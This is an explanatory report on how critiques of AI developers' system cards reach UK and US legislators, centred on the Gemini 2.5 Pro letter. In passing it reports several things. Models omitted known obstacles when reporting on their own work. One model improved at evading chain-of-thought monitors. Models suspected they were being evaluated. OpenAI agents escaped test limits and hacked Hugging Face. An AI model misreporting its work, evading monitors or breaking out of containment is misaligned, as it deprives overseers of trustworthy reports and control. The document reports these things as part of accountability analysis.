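# How outside critiques of AI system cards reach legislators and regulators

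## What system cards are, what developers promised, and how a critique can reach a policymaker

A system card is a report in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, how the company tested it for dangerous behavior, what risks the tests found and which safeguards are in place. The developer chooses which tests the card covers and when to publish it, usually on or near the day of the model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish such reports. Some are called "model cards", and the companies use the two names interchangeably. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic notes that it changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13, but a few lines later it refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

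No US law required a developer to publish a system card until January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Watchdog groups, journalists, researchers and commentators read the cards, or point out that one is missing, and some of their complaints appear in parliamentary letters, hearing records, statutes and filings with enforcers. It is often hard to tell whether a complaint changed what an official did.

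### What one card contains

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, covers both models. It has a change log and a safety overview, then sections on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, and their status under the Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The Preparedness assessment covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Within each category, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to decide the rating from "additional informational assessments". The card then covers safeguards and threat models.

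In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the ratings. Both models meet the Critical threshold, the framework's highest, for cybersecurity, and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released outside the company to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The overview also includes less favorable results. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) got worse in testing, and OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals in response. Both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. In some tests, the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before answering.

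Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement rating but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough if it were ever needed. He relied on OpenAI for both the rating and the description of the monitoring. Outside critics nearly always have to argue from the developer's own figures, because the developer ran most of the tests and wrote up the results. Samadi (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that a card puts the reasoning behind a release into a form that people can cite, compare and question. This at least gives a legislator who wants to challenge a company a document to cite.

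System cards can change after publication, though. Anthropic edited the Opus 4.6 card on February 6, 10 and 17, 2026. Some of the edits were trivial, such as changing one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to one about "all future frontier models" above that level. Anthropic explained that it was restoring the earlier card's language. But adding "frontier" narrowed the commitment, so a critic who quoted the first version would have quoted a broader one than Anthropic says it made.

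### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Critics had no statute to appeal to, so they measured the companies against their own promises. The first set of promises came on July 21, 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection.

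There are eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and the sixth is the one about system cards, although it does not use the term. The companies undertook to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them;
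- significant limits in performance that bear on where people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model is fit to deploy.

Under the first commitment the companies also agreed to disclose their procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

This is fairly specific for a voluntary text, and a reader can check a card against each of the four items. But the text sets no deadline, so a company that publishes a report a month after release can say that it kept its word. It also applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. The "current" frontier could mean the models of July 2023, in which case nearly every later flagship is in scope, or it could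 move forward with each release, in which case a company whose new model only matches a rival's would not have to publish a report.

Enforcement was the other gap. As PBS noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detail on who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. The White House described the commitments as a first step, to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

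Two international texts followed. In October 2023 Google and other companies agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct with similar language on public reporting, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article in Fortune. Critics have relied more on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. They include all seven White House companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), as well as xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. More organizations joined later, according to a February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul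 Summit 2024* (2024).

The signatories' main promise at Seoul was that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company would state the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and what it would do to stay below that point. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial archive copy from that September, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the system, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider, "as appropriate", results from internal evaluations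 and from external ones, such as those by independent evaluators or home governments.

Under paragraph VIII, each company explains how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments, civil society, academics and the public help assess the risks of its models, judge whether its safety framework is adequate, and check that the company follows it.

Those qualifiers leave companies a good deal of room. Paragraph VIII requires a company to explain outside involvement, not to have any, so a company can comply by stating that nobody outside took part. Saying nothing is harder to defend. The campaign group PauseAI relies on this difference in its briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which alleges that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I and the letter of paragraph VIII with its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second charge is stronger but still open to dispute,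 because paragraph VIII does not say that the explanation must cover each model separately, or where and when a company must give it. A general account of outside involvement might arguably be enough.

Some developers name the testers of each model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the research non-profit METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

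Paragraph VII has a wider exception. Companies should tell the public how they carry out the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they have their headquarters, which for Google and OpenAI is the United States. A British legislator who asks an American company what it showed to British testers therefore has a stronger basis in paragraph VIII, which mentions governments in general, than in paragraph VII.

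The Seoul text adds little about system cards. In the preamble, the signatories affirm a list of current best practices that follows the eight White House commitments almost item for item, including public reporting of capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. But the text omits the White House list of what a report should contain. A critic can therefore cite both texts when a developer fails to publish a card, but the White House commitments are more useful when a card lacks detail. PauseAI itself describes the Seoul commitments as voluntary and "not enforced in any jurisdiction".

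### Four complaints

Outside readers' complaints about system cards come in four main kinds, and an official needs different things to act on each.

A card can be missing or late. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after the tool first came out. In the same article, they faulted Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A legislator's aide can check this complaint by comparing two dates, without technical knowledge, though the developer may answer that the product was only a preview or an experiment.

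A card can be too short and lack detail, as critics said of Meta's report on Llama 4. In such cases, the aide needs some idea of how much detail is enough. The four items in the White House text are a start, but they don't specify how much a company must say about each.

A system card's headline conclusion can be stronger than its findings support. In November 2026, thezvi argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had no good basis for its confidence that the new model stayed below a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited METR's estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He accepted the card's conclusion on biological weapons and, tentatively, its rating of misalignment risk as low.

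In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had supported a similar conclusion partly on the grounds that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. METR's central figure is just short of a doubling. It also refers to a different internal model from the one Anthropic was releasing, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close. The estimate doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 crossed the line, but it makes it hard to support a confident statement that the model had not, and Mowshowitz was objecting to that confidence.

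Developers sometimes disclose findings that complicate their own risk ratings. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behavior by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. The company also disclosed that the model and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic says it also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside tests and interpretability research (attempts to read a model's internal workings). An official would need expert help to decide whether this evidence supports a "low" rating.

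The last complaint is that the developer broke its own safety framework. In 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for. A critic making this argument compares the framework with the card, and the dispute is usually about what the framework's wording requires. If the company signed the Seoul commitments, a real breach could also break a promise to governments, because signatories promised in paragraph VI to adhere to their commitments on thresholds and safeguards.

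### Routes into official action

The easiest route is a letter, because a legislator can write to a company based on a single article or briefing, without waiting for a committee or a majority. UK parliamentarians wrote to Google DeepMind in this way over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company can usually decline to answer, but the question is then on record under the legislator's name.

Critiques take longer to reach policymakers through testimony and committee papers. A critic testifies or submits written evidence, which puts the finding on the record in the critic's own words. Committee staff may then repeat it in a report, adapt it into a recommendation or ignore it.

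Lawmakers can pass a statute that turns a complaint about a missing document into a duty to publish one, as California did with SB 53. Codes of practice are less binding. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of July 2025 is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Outside groups can try to influence both statutes and codes while officials are still drafting them.

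A complaint to an attorney general or a regulator, by contrast, must rest on an existing legal duty that somebody may have breached. Consumer-protection law covers some false public statements, but a broken voluntary promise on its own gives an enforcer little basis for action.

Critics often have these routes in mind when they write. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn in April 2025 that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write and enforce clear transparency requirements. PauseAI gives a similar reason for pursuing Google, arguing that holding the company to account would protect the legitimacy of the summits and make future regulation easier to pass.

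### Telling influence from coincidence

An official act that follows a critique may owe a lot to it or nothing. The evidence for a link comes in three strengths.

- **Citation:** the official text cites the critique. This shows that the official, or someone on the staff, had it to hand. It leaves open whether the official would have acted anyway.
- **Participation:** the critics drafted the text, sponsored the bill or testified. The record then shows that they had access. Showing that they changed anything takes more, such as a draft in which their wording appears for the first time.
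- **Sequence:** only the order of events suggests a link. The critique came first, the official act came later, and nothing on paper connects them.

Bankston's remark is an example of the weakest kind. He called for enforceable transparency rules in April 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Complaints about missing cards may have produced the law, but the order of events is also consistent with other explanations. In July 2023, well before Gemini 2.5 Pro, the White House wrote that managing AI's risks would require new laws, rules and enforcement. At Seoul in May 2024, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the new commitments helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

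## The UK parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and five months later 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Before the letter, reporters noticed that the model had no model card, a campaign group compared their articles with the text of the Seoul commitments, and the group's volunteers asked legislators to sign. Most of these steps were documented, so readers can trace how the complaint changed.

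### From no card to a partial one

On March 25, 2025, Google released the model and said that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety testing. TIME later reported that within days Google had released the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. Google wrote on X that it wanted to get its most intelligent model "into more people's hands asap".

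Google gave reporters two answers about the missing card. On April 2 a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the London-based division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". She said that Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before a production launch. She said Google would publish a card at that launch and include the safety tests it had already run.

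Google had still not published a card by April 9. Nolan and Kahn had also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or its American counterpart had evaluated the model, but Google's statement did not address the question. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini. It might have ended that practice, or it might only have preferred not to discuss it.

Google published the first card on April 16, 22 days after the release, for a version it now called "Preview". PauseAI describes this as essentially the same model as the experimental one. Fortune counted six pages in the card and TIME counted eight. It had a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager documentation" and saw it as evidence of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. Google told Fortune that any suggestion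 it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a more detailed technical report with the final version of the model.

On April 28, 34 days after the release, Google updated the card with a 17-page document on specific evaluations. Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It published more technical reports by the end of June, but according to PauseAI, none identified the testers or disclosed whether they included a government.

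By the summer, the original complaint largely no longer applied, because Google had published a card and then a longer one. The remaining, narrower question was who outside the company had tested the model, and when.

### The memo

PauseAI compared the press reports with the wording of the commitments. Its briefing quotes two of the eight paragraphs, lists by date what Google did and told reporters, and ends with a verdict on each paragraph. The entries link to the news articles and to archived copies of the card from April 17 and May 2. Google had changed the card between those dates, so a parliamentary aide could compare the copies and confirm in a few minutes that the mention of external testers was a late addition.

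PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, citing the delay and the fact that the original card did not mention external testing. It also argues that Google "explicitly violated" paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders, because the company did not disclose whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked.

The memo shortens its quotation from paragraph I in a way that helps its case. It quotes the paragraph as saying that companies should consider results from "[…] external evaluations as appropriate", but the full sentence refers to "internal and external evaluations". Without the word "internal", it reads more like a duty to use outside evaluators. The memo also states that Google had described its testing as internal, but Google's April statement was looser, referring to testing "including" internal development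 evaluations and assurance evaluations.

PauseAI presented almost the same timeline to legislators, in the briefing that accompanied the letter, and to demonstrators, in an online version titled *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The online version ends with an invitation to a protest on June 30, 2025, which the group expected to be its largest so far, with more than 100 people. The briefing instead has a background section on artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that can do any cognitive task a person can), job losses and the risk of human extinction.

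### The letter and its signatories

PauseAI's volunteers then emailed their MPs asking them to sign. PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, on August 29. The letter accuses the company of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and relies mainly on paragraph VIII. It objects that no safety report accompanied the release, that the card that followed lacked substantive detail on external evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. It also rejects the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

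The letter is a little less accurate than the memo. It says the first card came "a month" after the release, though the gap was 22 days. It also says Google "refused to confirm" government involvement, but Nolan and Kahn had reported only that the company did not answer. Neither error affects the main charge.

The signatories asked Google DeepMind to do the following:

1. define "deployment" so that it covers any publicly accessible model;
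2. publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety evaluation reports of all future models;
3. name, for each release, the government agencies and independent third parties involved in testing, with the exact dates of their work.

All three requests are for further voluntary steps by the company. The letter makes no requests of ministers and does not call for a law, although Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that company pledges were "just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". The letter's narrow scope presumably made it easier to sign, because a legislator could support it without taking a position on an AI bill.

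TIME and Fortune both reported 60 signatories on the day. PauseAI UK's page later listed 63: 14 MPs, 20 peers, two bishops, and 27 members of the devolved legislatures (ten in Scotland, ten in Northern Ireland and seven in Wales). They came from more than ten parties. The best known include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Press reports of "60 U.K. lawmakers" were accurate, but fewer than a quarter of the final signatories sat in the House of Commons, and more than two in five sat in devolved legislatures, which cannot question the UK's technology ministers.

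### What Google disclosed in reply

TIME had the letter before it was published, and a Google DeepMind spokesperson emailed the magazine a response. The spokesperson wrote that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that UK AISI and other outside testers had helped check its models for safety, including Gemini 2.5. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google sent Fortune much the same statement.

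TIME also obtained the details that Google had withheld since April. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but acknowledged that UK AISI received the model only after its release on March 25.

Google's answer about its testers is the only result that can be tied to the letter with some confidence. Google had not answered the question in the spring, but did so when TIME was about to report that 60 parliamentarians were asking it. TIME's persistence may have mattered as much as the signatures. Google gave the answer to a journalist, and it met only part of the letter's third request because it named some of the testers but did not give the dates of their work.

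Google's disclosure gave at least part of the explanation that paragraph VIII asks for, but it also showed that UK AISI got the model late. The letter had criticised only Google's silence about the institute, and late access is arguably worse. Testing after a release can still lead a company to fix safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

Google's statement described the institute's checks as part of its "development process". For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is true only if the experimental release still counted as development, which the letter disputed. TIME gives no dates for the three private testers, so it is unclear whether they also had to wait.

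### Was an "experimental" release a deployment?

Doshi described experimental releases as limited, but a release to hundreds of millions of people is hard to call limited. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared the release to a carmaker selling a vehicle and asking the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison assumes that Google had skipped its tests, which Google denied, but it fits the complaint about using the public to find faults.

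Still, the parliamentarians asked Google to "establish clear definitions" of deployment, which suggests the letter's drafters did not think the Seoul text had settled the term's meaning. California later defined "deploy" in SB 53.

Whether the March 25 release was a "deployment" matters less than either side implied. Paragraph I calls for a risk assessment before deployment, and Google maintained that it had tested the model before that date. If it had, it met that part of the paragraph either way. If it hadn't, its only defense would be that the release was "experimental" and therefore not a deployment. Outsiders had no report from which to judge whether Google had done the testing. Google used the "experimental" label mainly to explain why the model card was late.

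### Letter or spirit

The wording favors Google on the question of lateness, since the Seoul text, like the White House commitments, sets no deadline for publishing a report. But a literal reading is hard to reconcile with what most people would have understood in May 2024. A promise to inform the public about a new model's risks is of little use if the information arrives after millions of people have started using the model. If Google had wanted a grace period of a month or two, it could have written one into its commitments.

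Such a grace period is defensible, however, because a strict release-day deadline could push a company to rush its evaluations or pull safety staff off more useful work to finish the card. A deadline tied to release would also do nothing about the risks from a model the company is already using internally, which may be much of the danger. With a one-month allowance, Google's first card would have been on time and the fuller version three days late. By that measure the delay looks minor, and the first card's lack of detail was the bigger failing.

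PauseAI's concern about timing is partly about testing. If Google had finished a full set of dangerous-capability tests before March 25, it is fair to ask why it needed another 34 days to describe them. The company may have been slow to write them up or to clear the text for publication. The delay is a reason to ask what Google had tested by the release date, but it doesn't prove that the tests were missing.

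UK AISI's late access to the model is the best evidence that Google departed from the spirit of paragraph I. It is harder to show that Google breached the wording, which includes the qualifier "as appropriate". The paragraph does not give UK AISI a right to see an American company's model before release, even if a division based in London developed it.

Whether Google violated Paragraph VIII is a closer call. In a document on the OECD's transparency website, Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs another signal about how close a model is to its critical capability levels, the thresholds in its safety framework. Read generously, this explains how outsiders take part. But readers cannot tell from "may" whether any did, and Google left a direct question about this unanswered from April until August. PauseAI is right that this defeats the purpose of the paragraph,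 but "explicitly violated" is too strong because the paragraph leaves the timing and form of the explanation open.

### Whether Google was the right target

Several other companies had done as badly or worse. OpenAI published its safety report for Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025, the same delay as Google's. It declined to publish any report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one, in Nolan's judgment. xAI, which had also signed the commitments at Seoul, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report for it by the time the letter came out.

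Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was concerned about the other cases too and had picked Google because it was close by. That was a sensible reason for a British campaign, because MPs have more standing with a company that employs people in London and wants to work with the UK government. Google DeepMind also had a better reputation for safety than Meta or xAI, so it had more to lose, and fewer people knew that it had fallen short.

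The drawback of the letter's focus on Google is that 60 parliamentarians publicly rebuked a company that published late and with little detail, while a company that published nothing got a paragraph near the end of the coverage. If rivals conclude that a good reputation attracts scrutiny, they have less incentive to earn one. The letter's claim that Google was "among the first" to abandon the commitments is defensible, but someone who read only the letter would not learn that other companies had abandoned them too.

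### What ministers told Parliament

Before winning office in 2024, Labour's Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He then became technology secretary, and in February 2025 there were reports that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

MPs had raised the Gemini case with Kyle's department before the letter was written. On June 24, 2025, one asked whether Kyle would hold discussions with Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments, according to *Google* (2025), a page on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament. On July 2, Kyle was asked what assessment he had made, in a question that named Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to another Parallel Parliament page also titled *Google* (2025).

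Feryal Clark, a junior minister, gave both questions the same answer. She said that the government expected all signatories to "stand by their agreements", that UK AISI was in ongoing discussions with the major developers, and that the government welcomed a safety framework Google had recently published. She did not assess Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came within days of PauseAI's protest, though neither mentions the group. The letter cannot have prompted them.

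Google's only known response to the letter is its statements to the press. PauseAI UK's page for the letter does not include a written reply to the signatories.

In October 2025, an MP asked about making pre-deployment tests of advanced models mandatory. The new minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that UK AISI tested models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

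PauseAI's access to Parliament is clearest in a debate on AI safety held on December 10, 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, who had signed the letter, opened the debate. He thanked Miller and a colleague from PauseAI for helping him prepare and urged all MPs to read the group's briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also complained that UK AISI depends on companies' good will. Ben Lake, another signatory, called for a global prohibition on superintelligence until people can understand and control it.

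Neither man mentioned the letter or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who had not signed the letter, came closest. She told the minister that she did not "completely agree" that AI companies were keeping to international agreements, and asked whether an AI bill would include mandatory evaluations of frontier models before release. Narayan answered that the government does not speculate on legislation. PauseAI had clearly helped to shape the debate, but the case it had carefully documented played no visible part in it.

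### Google's later cooperation with UK AISI

Google appears to have given UK AISI earlier access to its next major model, Gemini 3. On January 2, 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had matched Google DeepMind's "provision of pre-deployment access" to the institute for that model. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute had received, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His answer neither confirmed nor denied the premise about Google. This time, the government withheld from Parliament the information that the letter had asked Google to publish for every model.

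The government and Google DeepMind had by then signed a memorandum of understanding. Answering for the government in the Lords on December 29, 2025, Baroness Lloyd said the memorandum was non-binding and supported the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). In a February answer, she said the company would give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

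Together these developments address much of what had gone wrong with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter and embarrassment over the August coverage may have contributed, but the only evidence for this is the order of events. The government gave its own action plan as the reason for the memorandum. Google had shared earlier Gemini models with the institute, so Google may simply have returned to its usual practice.

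### The call for an AI bill

On September 14, 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, states that developers deal with UK AISI "on a voluntary basis" and that the institute has no statutory power. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block its release if it poses unacceptable risks. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that the committee wanted a statutory body that could do both and could withdraw risky systems.

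These proposals would close the gap that the Gemini case exposed. Two of the letter's signatories, Baroness Kennedy and Sir Desmond Swayne, also attended the Joint Committee on Human Rights' evidence session on October 29 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Swayne and another signatory, Baroness Chakrabarti, attended a session on February 4 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Google's global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, gave evidence in January.

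However, no document links the letter to the committee's recommendation. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* gives the committee's deadline for written evidence as September 5, 2025, a week after the letter, so the inquiry was almost certainly under way before the letter appeared. The inquiry mainly concerned discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. On the danger of systems escaping human control, the report cited a more recent event, OpenAI's security incident of July 2026, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

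The chair of another committee had already raised the same incident. On September 4, 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how confident the government was in developers' pre-deployment evaluations and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. PauseAI had raised both issues a year earlier in response to a late model card, whereas Onwurah was responding to the break-in and did not mention Gemini.

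The government had until November 14, 2026, to respond to the Joint Committee. The deadline passed "with no commitments", according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group and other organizations wrote to the prime minister to complain.

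## Letters from US senators and representatives to AI developers

Members of the US Congress have sent AI developers more demanding letters than the one to Google DeepMind, with lists of questions and deadlines for answers. In July 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI after employees accused the company of rushing its safety tests. In December 2025, four senators wrote to eight companies about the shortcomings of system cards. In August 2026, 29 House members wrote to OpenAI because its agents had broken into another company. Only the December 2025 letters were mainly about system cards, and they drew the least visible response.

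### The 2024 letter to OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, without a system card. Several of the company's senior safety staff resigned that spring, and others complained to reporters. In a July 12 Washington Post article, a former employee called the company's safety work "rushed and not very solid".

On July 22, 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024). They asked twelve questions and requested answers by August 13. The senators did not mention GPT-4o. They cited the Post's article only in footnotes, once with other press reports and once beside a question about whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release.

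The senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, whether it would stop enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it, and how staff could raise safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to commit to giving US agencies its next foundation model for testing before release, and to document how it planned to meet its 2023 commitments to the White House. The last request came closest to asking for a system card, because those commitments include a public report on every significant new model.

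Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, nearly two weeks before the deadline. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, he wrote that OpenAI would uphold the 20% promise "over multiple years". He also said the company would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements except where they were mutual, and pointed to a new safety and security committee. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, on an agreement to give the institute early access to OpenAI's next foundation model.

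The senators mostly got OpenAI to put existing decisions in writing. The company had already announced in May that it would stop using and enforcing the non-disparagement clauses, and Altman described the talks with the institute as in progress.

OpenAI's written statements still had some value, because other legislators could hold the company to them. Kwon had described an anonymous hotline for employees, and in a letter of August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many reports it had received and how many had reached the board (Office of Sen. Warren, 2024). She also asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety reviews since an employee warned that it had rushed GPT-4o through a compressed timeline, and whether the agreement with the institute would let the government delay or stop a release.

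OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card that same day, 87 days after the model's release, 17 days after the senators' letter and eight days after Kwon's reply. Only the timing suggests that the letter led OpenAI to publish the card sooner. OpenAI had said at the May launch that it would publish a card, and the senators had not asked for one.

### The December 2025 letters on system cards

On December 16, 2025, Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Coons, both Democrats, and Katie Britt and James Lankford, both Republicans, wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, and the companion chatbot companies Character.AI and Luka. According to the Office of Sen. Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), the senators wanted commitments to timely, consistent disclosures around model releases. They also wanted long-term research into how chatbots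 affect users' emotional and psychological wellbeing.

Harm to children prompted the letters. In their letter to Altman, included in the Office of Sen. Schatz's *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, the senators cited reports of chatbots that engaged in suicidal fantasies with children, drafted suicide notes and gave instructions on self-harm. They reasoned that a company that struggles with fairly well-understood risks may also struggle with more complex ones, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They asked companies to keep the promises on national security risks that many had made in Seoul or in support of the G7 code.

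This reasoning is plausible but not rigorous. A company might test carefully for help with biological weapons and still neglect what its chatbot tells a teenager, because the two problems need different tests and safeguards. But the reasoning let the senators treat child safety and national security as a single disclosure problem, which probably made it easier for members of both parties to sign.

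The senators called model and system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". They then listed what was wrong with them:

- disclosure can be "inconsistent or insufficient";
- companies may not publish a card when they launch the product;
- the cards can lack a standard form;
- developers decide what counts as a major release, sometimes without explaining why;
- companies may not update a card with new information about a model that people are still using, including changes to user safeguards.

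Nearly all of these are differences between a card and a nutrition label. US regulators prescribe which nutrients a food label must list and in what format, and the label is on the package when the customer buys it. A food company cannot omit the sodium figure on the grounds that the product has changed only slightly. The comparison works less well for readers, because a shopper can use a food label in a few seconds, while few parents will read a technical report before letting a child use a chatbot. The senators seem to have recognized this, since they also described the disclosures as material for third-party evaluators, organizations and governments.

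### Whose critique was it?

Several items on the list closely match complaints outsiders had already published. Reporters and the UK parliamentarians had objected to Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's decision not to publish a card for GPT-4.1 was an example of the discretion the senators criticized. The complaint about out-of-date cards was less prominent in that coverage. It is particularly relevant to consumer chatbots, because a company may add parental controls or change its age limits long after releasing a model.

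The body of the letter does not credit any watchdog, journalist or researcher with finding these faults, and says only that "reports have emerged" about the harm to children. The senators' appeal to the Seoul commitments suggests that they or their staff knew the earlier arguments, since critics of Google had relied on the same text. But a staff member could also have found most of these faults by looking at a few cards and their dates.

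The 2025 letter cited the Seoul commitments and the G7 code, even though the White House commitments, which Schatz had cited in his 2024 letter, are more specific about the contents of a report. Perhaps the two Republicans preferred not to rely on promises that the Biden administration had negotiated. Neither Character.AI nor Luka was among the original signatories at Seoul, so the appeal to past promises was weakest against those two companies, whose main product is a chatbot companion.

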